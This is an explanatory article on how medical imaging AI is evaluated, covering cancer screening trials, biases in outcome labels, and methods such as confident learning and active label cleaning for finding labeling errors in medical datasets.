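*End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning on low-dose chest computed tomography* (Ardila et al., 2019) describes a model trained to predict which patients in a lung screening program would receive a cancer diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.944 on 6,716 cases from a large American trial, and it did about as well on 1,139 cases from elsewhere. Without the patient's earlier scans, six radiologists had a false-positive rate 11 percentage points higher than the model's and a false-negative rate 5 points higher. With them, the radiologists and the model performed about equally. Jacobs and van Ginneken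 argued in a 2019 commentary that the claims were too strong and that the model needed more validation.

Earlier images therefore seem to help radiologists more than they helped this model. A much larger mammography study found something similar. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an updated version of McKinney's model, which looked only at the current mammogram, on 115,973 women from five British screening services. Among women attending for the first time, the model would have recalled 7.1% for further tests, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and it found slightly more cancers. Among women with earlier mammograms, it found more cancers than the readers but also recalled more women.

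Across all the women, the model had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first reader. This means about 200 more cancers detected and 1,000 more unnecessary recalls, or five recalls for each additional cancer. The researchers had chosen a sensitive threshold, and they suggest that matching the readers' specificity would reduce false alarms while keeping the detection rate competitive.

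### Knee pain that the standard grade doesn't explain

Doctors grade knee arthritis on X-rays with the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s. HealthITAnalytics' *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities* reports that the scale was developed in white British populations. Black patients in the US have more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays receive the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

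In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. The training labels were the patients' own pain scores on a 100-point questionnaire, so the network didn't have to imitate radiologists' grades. The researchers then tested it on 1,295 patients they had set aside.

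On average, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Differences in the network's score accounted for 43% of this gap, compared with 9% for differences in Kellgren-Lawrence grade. The network's score also explained more of the extra pain among poorer and less educated patients. According to slides published by the National Academies, it explained 2.0 times as much of the income gap as the Kellgren-Lawrence grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the education gap.

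This is evidence of a shared error in the grading scale. A radiologist can apply the scale perfectly and still miss damage that it doesn't include. A panel of specialists could agree on almost every knee and miss the same damage, and a network trained on their grades would learn to ignore it. If Pierson and colleagues had tested their network against radiologists' grades, the extra information it found would have been counted as error.

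The grade can affect who gets a knee replacement, since doctors consider the severity of the arthritis as well as the pain. According to the National Academies slides, using the network's score instead of the radiologist's grade would double the share of knees that qualify for surgery among Black patients with severe pain.

Pain is a less direct measure of joint damage than a biopsy is of cancer. It varies with sleep, mood and work, and the network's score left more than half of the racial gap in pain unexplained. The network might also have detected something in the X-ray that correlates with pain without causing it, such as signs of weight or race. Pierson and colleagues found that networks did better when trained on data that included Black, poorer and less educated patients than on equally large sets without them. This could mean that those patients have kinds of damage that are rare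 in others, but a network that only recognized a patient's group would also need examples from that group to learn how much pain to predict. A stronger test of the damage explanation is whether the score predicts pain separately among Black patients and among other patients.

Pierson and colleagues trained and tested their network on patients' reports, so it did not surpass its labelers, the patients. The study matters because it shows how much the usual labels can leave out.

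### How the choice of outcome can change the winner

Outcome labels have errors too, and these often depend on what the readers decided. Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 100 of them have breast cancer. Readers recall 400 women, including 70 with cancer. A model also flags 400 women, including 80 with cancer, 60 of whom the readers had recalled too. Of the 30 cancers the readers missed, 15 cause symptoms within two years and 15 remain undetected. The model had flagged 10 in each group.

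| How the study identifies cancer | Cancers counted | Found by readers | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies of the women whom readers recalled | 70 | 70 (100%) | 60 (86%) |
| The same biopsies plus two years of follow-up | 85 | 70 (82%) | 70 (82%) |
| A perfect test for every woman on the day | 100 | 70 (70%) | 80 (80%) |

The same readings make the readers look better than the model, equal to it or worse, depending on which cancers are counted. In the first row, the readers can't miss a cancer because doctors looked for cancer only in the women the readers recalled. With this verification bias, the 20 cancers that only the model found also count as false alarms.

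Kelly and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found, but 54.1% when they added cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one, up to 39 months later. The first figure comes from biopsy-confirmed cancers but still depends heavily on readers' opinions, because someone had to recall each woman before a biopsy could confirm her cancer. The model had learned from outcomes, so the first calculation is close to testing it on readers' opinions.

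Longer follow-up finds more of the slow-growing cancers, but it also counts cancers that weren't there at the time of the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 119 women who had developed cancer between screenings. In 82 of them (69%), they found no sign of cancer even in hindsight. A model may have been able to detect some of those cancers, but others were probably not there yet.

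A model can also appear to predict a later cancer by coincidence. Kelly and colleagues' model flagged 25% of the women who developed cancer before their next screening, but it had marked the place where the cancer appeared in only 58% of those cases, or about 15% of all such cancers. It also flagged nearly 6% of women who stayed free of cancer, so by chance alone it would have flagged some women who later developed an unrelated cancer.

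Biopsies depend on human judgment too. A needle can miss the tumor, and a pathologist can misread the sample. In the example, 330 of the women the readers recalled don't have cancer. If all of them had biopsies and pathologists mistakenly diagnosed cancer in 2%, the study would record about seven cancers that don't exist. The readers would get credit for finding them because they had recalled those women, and the model would be marked wrong whenever it had correctly called one of them healthy.

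The hardest problem is that some real cancers would never have harmed the patient. If the 15 hidden cancers in the example are dangerous but slow-growing, the model's 80% against the readers' 70% reflects a real advantage. If all 15 would have stayed harmless, finding 10 of them only exposes those women to needless treatment, and the model and the readers found equal numbers of the cancers that mattered. Doctors can't reliably tell from a biopsy which cancers would stay harmless, and once they have treated a cancer, nobody can observe what it would have done.

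Giving a more sensitive test to people whom readers considered healthy can reduce verification bias. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which enrolled women whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative but an AI tool had scored in the top 6.9%. The trial randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. The scans can confirm cancers that only the AI suspected, but they can't reveal cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed, because women with lower scores weren't scanned. To estimate how many cancers both missed, a study would also have to scan a random sample of the women whom neither had flagged.

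### The MASAI trial

Screening programs want to know what happens when radiologists use a model, which accuracy studies of the model alone don't measure. The largest randomized evidence comes from the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), whose final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) covers 105,934 women randomly assigned to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the images. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

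The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and this result does so. It doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval extends from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

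The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening, and sensitivity would have risen just as much if those extra cancers were harmless. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of known cancers that screening found. According to the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With AI, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, as it was without AI, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%.

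For every 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers, but only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. The remaining 1.2 would have been found at the next screening, later or never. The position paper argues that they suggest a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to find such cancers, but some small invasive tumors also grow very slowly. The next round of screening could help settle the question. If AI mostly led to earlier diagnoses, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

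MASAI tested radiologists working with AI. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, and radiologists made the recall decisions. Even a perfect result would not have shown that the software read mammograms better than they did, because part of the benefit could have come from assigning a second radiologist to the riskiest ones. The trial therefore doesn't fit any of the four combinations of training labels and test standards, which apply to a model working by itself.

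Most evidence on AI alone still comes from past mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares an older and a newer version of a commercial system on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or which appeared after screening, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update improved the system only at recognizing cancers that radiologists could already find.

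### When radiologists overrule the model

British screening programs use two readers and send disagreements to a further review called arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if the model in Kelly and colleagues' study replaced the second reader. Their final analysis included past mammograms from 45,602 women at two centers. They had 22 readers work in pairs to arbitrate the cases that would have needed it.

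Before arbitration, the human reader and the model together had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of the cancers found at the next screening. A pair of human readers had flagged 15% and 13%, respectively. After arbitration, the figures fell to 9% and 8% with the model and to 6% for both types without it. The arbitrators' decisions not to recall the women concerned eliminated most of the model's apparent ability to find cancers earlier.

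The arbitrators overruled 93 of the model's correct recalls, 80 of which were for cancers that doctors diagnosed only later. They may have had good reasons. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the model had marked the wrong place, and in another 20 it had marked the right place along with other suspicious areas. Three quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones and the model could not.

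The arbitrators also dismissed 2,307 of the model's false alarms, about 25 for each correct recall they overruled. Arbitrators who trusted the model more might have caught some cancers years earlier but would have recalled many more healthy women. Replacing the second reader with the model left sensitivity and specificity about the same and cut the estimated reading time by 40%. However, some mammograms were unsuitable for the model and would still need two human readers.

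Thresholds chosen on older images worked poorly for new patients. Kelly and colleagues ran the model in the background at 12 London screening sites in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. With the old thresholds, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The model still ranked the images well, with an AUC of 0.98 measured against cancers found within three months. The researchers suspect that newer X-ray machines and changes in the patients contributed to the high recall rates. After they adjusted the thresholds, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

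Using a model as an extra reader gives more direct evidence that it can find cancers people miss. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and reviewers then re-examined the cases that only the AI had flagged. This extra review led to 70 more recalls, which found 24 cancers that the double reading had missed. About one in three of the extra recalls found cancer, compared with about one in five of all recalls in the program. The AI may have flagged other missed cancers too, because the reviewers didn't recall every woman it flagged, and those they didn't recall had no immediate further tests.

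## Using disagreement between model and label to find mistakes in medical datasets

When a model and a label disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Experts can find labeling mistakes by re-examining only those images instead of checking the whole dataset. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) used this method on images from Lifeline Express, a nationwide program in China that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy.

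They ran an existing algorithm on 736,083 photographs from 237,824 people. Graders had already labeled each photograph as showing referable disease or not, with the cutoff at "preproliferative" on the English scale. A first grader looked at each photograph, a second checked all the positive results but only 15% of the negative ones, and a more senior grader settled disagreements.

Two ophthalmologists then graded a random sample of the photographs on which the algorithm and the label disagreed, without knowing either answer. If the two disagreed, a senior colleague decided. The researchers also checked a smaller number of photographs on which the algorithm and the label agreed.

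| Label | Algorithm | Photographs | Re-examined | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 9,339 | 880 | 63.6% |
| Negative | Positive | 57,886 | 2,710 | 5.2% |
| Positive | Positive | 36,401 | 200 | 2.5% |
| Negative | Negative | 632,457 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The label was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time when the algorithm found no referable disease in a photograph labeled positive, but almost always right when the algorithm flagged a photograph labeled negative. Some of the photographs wrongly labeled positive showed no retinopathy at all, and in 28% of those the likely cause of the error was severe short-sightedness, which also changes how the retina looks. Of the cases that graders had missed, 42% showed scars from earlier laser treatment.

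If the sample is typical, about 8,900 of the disputed labels were wrong, or 1.2% of the whole dataset. Correcting them raised the algorithm's measured sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1% and its specificity from 91.6% to 92.1%. (The abstract's figures of 92.5% and 98.5% are from an earlier laboratory test.) Sensitivity rose so much because only 6% of the photographs had positive labels. The wrongly positive labels made up 0.8% of the dataset but 13% of all positive labels, and each had counted as an error by the algorithm.

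### Ranking the labels by suspicion

The Lifeline Express algorithm had learned from other photographs. Developers who have no such model can train one on the dataset they want to check:

1. Split the images into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and have it predict the fourth, then rotate until every image has a prediction.
2. Rank the images by how strongly the prediction conflicts with the label.
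3. Have experts read the images at the top of the list again.
4. Correct the labels that the experts reject, retrain the model and make a new list.

The predictions have to come from a model that didn't train on the image being checked, because a large network can memorize wrong labels. The expert can also misread the image. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabeling can leave errors in place or add new ones.

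### Confident learning

The simplest rule flags every label that differs from the model's top answer. It works poorly for rare findings because models often give them low probabilities even when they are present. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) instead sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class across the images labeled with it. The method treats an image as probably belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, the method picks the most probable one, and if none does, it leaves the image out of its counts.

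Suppose ten retinal photographs have these labels and predictions.

| Label | Model's probability of disease | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | Diseased |
| Diseased | 0.10 | Healthy |
| Healthy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 | Healthy |
| Healthy | 0.25 | Neither |
| Healthy | 0.45 | Diseased |

The threshold for "diseased" is 0.40, the average disease probability of the four photographs labeled diseased (0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.10). The threshold for "healthy" is 0.83, the average probability of health in the six labeled healthy. Two photographs, one labeled diseased and the other healthy, have a disease probability of 0.45. The method accepts the "diseased" label and flags the "healthy" one as a possible mistake. A plain 50% cutoff would do the opposite.

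Counting the photographs gives this matrix.

| | Probably diseased | Probably healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled diseased | 3 | 1 |
| Labeled healthy | 1 | 4 |

The numbers off the diagonal are the suspected errors. The second row adds up to five, but six photographs have that label, so the method multiplies the row by 6/5, which gives 1.2 and 4.8. Adding the off-diagonal numbers then gives an estimate of 2.2 wrong labels out of ten. Northcutt and colleagues suggest ranking the suspected errors for review by the probability of the recorded label minus that of the most probable alternative. The photograph labeled diseased, with a probability of disease of 0.10, scores 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 and comes first.

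Under certain conditions, the method provably finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. This rarely holds in medical datasets, because readers make more mistakes on difficult images. Even for photographs of everyday objects, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the labels the method flagged didn't match the errors people recognized.

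In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) tested confident learning on four small medical image datasets after randomly changing 5% of the labels to wrong ones. They compared it with their own method, ALED, which uses the features a network computes just before its final answer. ALED fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and flags an image if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class. The table gives results for one of the two networks they used.

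| Images | Errors found by confident learning | Flagged labels that were wrong | Errors found by ALED | Flagged labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 42% | 94% | 85% | 84% |
| Blood cells | 29% | 100% | 91% | 96% |
| Retinal photographs | 14% | 26% | 47% | 32% |
| Breast images | 0% | 0% | 7% | 29% |

In a separate experiment with 10% wrong labels on the chest X-rays, removing the images that ALED flagged cut the retrained network's test errors by 34%, compared with 6% for confident learning. Finding more of the errors helped more than discarding a few good images hurt. But on the retinal photographs, about two thirds of the labels ALED flagged were correct. Automatically deleting every flagged image would lose these, whereas an expert could review the labels and keep them. These tests also used random errors, which should be the easiest kind for a model to detect.

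### Active label cleaning

Experts' time is limited, and some images need several opinions. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank images so that experts first see the ones that are probably mislabeled and easy to settle. For an image with one recorded label, the score is

−ln p(recorded label) − H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

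The first term is large when the model assigns the label a low probability. The entropy, H, is large when the model spreads probability across several possible answers.

Suppose two photographs are labeled "no disease", and the model gives that answer a probability of 5% for both. For photograph A, it gives "moderate" 90% and "mild" 5%. For photograph B, it gives them 47.5% each. The cross-entropy between label and prediction is 3.0 for both, but the entropy of the prediction is 0.39 for A and 0.86 for B. Subtracting the entropy gives A a score of 2.6 and B a score of 2.1. Experts will probably agree quickly about A, while B may take several readings. For each image, experts add new readings to the recorded label until one answer has a majority, then move on to the next image.

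With only two possible answers, the score becomes (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) ÷ p], where p is the probability of the recorded label. This falls steadily as p rises from 0 to 0.5, so the entropy term doesn't change the order of the images on which the model contradicts the label. Bernhardt and colleagues likewise found that the term made little difference on chest X-rays with yes-or-no labels, and left it out.

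The X-rays were 26,684 images from ChestX-ray14 that radiologists had reviewed for signs of pneumonia. The researchers treated the radiologists' answers as correct. They derived the noisy labels, about 13% of which were wrong, mostly from the dataset's original labels, which had been mined from radiology reports. They simulated expert relabeling by drawing new labels from the radiologists' answers. Relabeling images in the order ranked by a standard network took a third as many new readings to reach 90% correct labels as choosing images at random.

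The real saving could be smaller. For nearly half of the images, the mined label was "consolidation" or "infiltration", which may or may not mean pneumonia. The researchers gave those images the radiologists' answer and then flipped 10% at random. These artificial errors make up about 37% of all the label errors, and they replaced some of the hardest real errors. The target was also modest, since 87% of the labels were already correct.

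Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning labels in the evaluation set before those in the training set, because wrong evaluation labels can lead a developer to choose the worse model. In one of their experiments, on everyday photographs with 40% wrong labels, a model with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9%, while one with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5%. After they relabeled the top 20% of the list, the better model led by less than a point. They also advise against using the model under test to choose which labels to check.

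### Methods without an expert

Many methods have the model ignore, down-weight or replace labels during training, without expert review. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, December 2025) compared ten of them with ordinary training, using artificial errors on four medical collections and real errors on three others. The table gives accuracy for ordinary training and five of the methods, averaged over the last five training rounds. In the tissue column, half the labels were wrong, and the errors depended on what the image looked like.

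| Method | Colon tissue, artificial errors | DRTiD (retina) | Kaggle DR+ (retina) | CheXpert (chest X-ray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.5% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-teaching | 86.5% | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix | 82.4% | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| DISC | 82.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 31.4% |
| CDR | 59.1% | 50.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| SCE | 56.2% | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |

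Co-teaching, DivideMix and DISC, which select images whose labels appear correct, did best on the artificial errors but worse than ordinary training on every dataset with real errors. Of the ten methods tested, six did worse than ordinary training on DRTiD, and eight did worse on each of the other two real datasets. CDR and SCE limit how strongly the network can adapt to individual labels instead of selecting images. They gave small to moderate gains on the real errors but little or no benefit on the tissue images.

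The selection methods often mistake rare findings for errors. In Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects the images whose labels it predicts most easily and passes them to the other. Early in training, a network has seen few examples of a rare disease, so it assigns the correct label a low probability. On a set of skin lesion images with 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching soon discarded every correctly labeled image of two rare classes and ended up recognizing neither.

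On DRTiD, where community health workers had labeled the training photographs and experts set the test answers, Co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe grades of retinopathy. DISC recognized almost nothing except healthy eyes. A screening model can therefore reach 45% overall accuracy while missing nearly all disease.

Stopping training earlier helped more on that dataset. When Ma and colleagues chose the round with the highest accuracy on noisily labeled tuning photographs, ordinary training reached 59.4%, better than any of the ten methods under the same rule. They also modified DISC, partly by giving rare classes a lower threshold for keeping an image. This raised its final accuracy to 57.2% on DRTiD, 68.5% on Kaggle DR+ and 40.7% on CheXpert, slightly above the best of the original ten on each. They did not test methods designed specifically for medical images, because no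 public code was available, and those might do better.

### Mistakes the model has learned

Ranking by disagreement can't find an error that the model shares with its labels. In the 90/10 example, readers are right on 80% of the easy images and 30% of the hard ones, and the model gives their most common answer. With one reader's label for each of 1,000 images, the result would be:

| Images | Model and label | Number | Label |
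|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Agree | 720 | Correct |
| Easy | Disagree | 180 | Wrong |
| Hard | Agree | 70 | Wrong |
| Hard | Disagree | 30 | Correct |

The experts receive 210 images, of which 180 have wrong labels. The share of wrong labels is even higher at the top of the list, because the model is more confident on the easy images. If the experts make no mistakes, their corrections reduce the share of wrong labels in the dataset from 25% to 7%. But all 70 remaining errors are on hard images, where 70% of the labels are still wrong, so a retrained model will learn the same mistake.

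Automatically replacing the label with the model's answer is worse, because the 30 correct labels on hard images become wrong too, leaving every hard image mislabeled. CheXNeXt's relabeling carried a similar risk, although it could only add positive labels.

### How checking only disagreements inflates the score

The model in this example is right on 900 of the 1,000 images. Measured against the original labels, its accuracy is only 79%, because its correct answers on the 180 easy images with wrong labels count as errors. After the experts correct those labels, the model agrees with the labels on 970 images and appears to be 97% accurate, because the 70 hard images on which the model and the label are both wrong still count as correct.

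The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises companies not to calculate accuracy from the revised labels. Its 2007 guidance describes 220 patients who receive a new test and an older, imperfect one. The two tests agree on 211 patients but are both wrong about seven of them. If a perfect test settles only the nine disagreements, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 97.8%, but its true sensitivity is 86.3%. A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also reports that the practice is usually discouraged because it produces biased estimates.

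The measured agreement can only rise, whoever settles the disagreements. According to the guidance, even a coin toss would improve it. In the Lifeline Express study, tossing a coin for every disputed photograph would have raised the algorithm's sensitivity to 93.3% and its specificity to 95.7%, both higher than after the real correction. The increase from 79.6% to 92.1% is therefore weak evidence by itself. The better evidence is that ophthalmologists who didn't know the algorithm's answer agreed with it on 560 of the 880 photographs that only the graders had called positive.

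The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. In the 90/10 example, the model and the label agree on 790 images. Experts who check 79 of them should find about seven wrong labels. The sample is a tenth of the agreements, so about 70 of the 790 are wrong, and the corrected accuracy is (970 − 70) ÷ 1,000, or 90%. With such a small sample, this estimate could easily be off by several percentage points.

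Wang and colleagues checked some of the photographs on which the graders and the algorithm agreed, found few errors and concluded that correcting them would hardly change the result. But if their error rates hold across the whole dataset, the graders and the algorithm both wrongly called about 900 photographs positive and both missed about 600 cases. Including these errors lowers the algorithm's sensitivity from 92.1% to 90.5%. The rate for missed cases is based on a single error in 1,000 photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be more than five times as high, which would lower sensitivity to about 85%. In the Thai screening study, a larger check of agreements lowered the model's measured sensitivity by 11 points.

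This bias can also distort a comparison between a model and a human reader. In the simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard strongly biased the difference between two tests only when one test shared the standard's errors and the other did not. The same condition arises when a model is scored against the kind of labels it learned from and compared with a reader from outside the group of labelers.

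### Evidence that doesn't come from the same labels

Checking a random sample of cases where the model and label agree reveals shared errors only if the reviewers can see what the labelers missed. If the image doesn't show the disease clearly enough, reviewers need another type of scan or test to find the error, such as a CT scan to check a chest X-ray.

Later outcomes can also show that a label was wrong. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 paper on tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, describes a study of people who lived with a tuberculosis patient. The routine test of a single sputum sample detected only 7 of the 23 people who had the disease at the start. Of the people with a high score from the X-ray software but a negative routine test, more than 30% turned out to have tuberculosis after further samples or follow-up. If the study had used only the routine test, it would have counted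 these people as the software's false positives.

Rereading the reports from which labels were extracted can expose systematic errors in the labeling software. When Yamagishi had GPT-5.4 reread chest CT reports, it could correct findings that the older software had misread, however often the software had made the same mistake. But radiologists reviewed only reports on which the two sets of labels differed, so they would have missed any errors the two sets shared.

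A second model helps find labeling mistakes if it learned from different people's labels. The Lifeline Express algorithm could catch some of the program's habitual errors because it hadn't trained on the program's grades. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest ranking images with several kinds of model to reduce the influence of any one model's bias, though they may all learn the same error.

Reviewing a few images from each subgroup can be very efficient, because a shared error makes most of the labels in some group wrong. The manual audit of ChestX-ray14 revealed the problem with emphysema using only 50 images per class. Checking five images labeled emphysema would probably have been enough to raise suspicion, while a random sample of five from the whole collection might not have included any.

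Subgroup review is harder when nobody knows which group to examine, as with the X-rays showing chest drains in ChestX-ray14. A consistent shift along a grading scale, like the one PANDA-PLUS found in prostate grades, may not stand out in any subgroup. Detecting it requires new grades from people who didn't assign the original ones.
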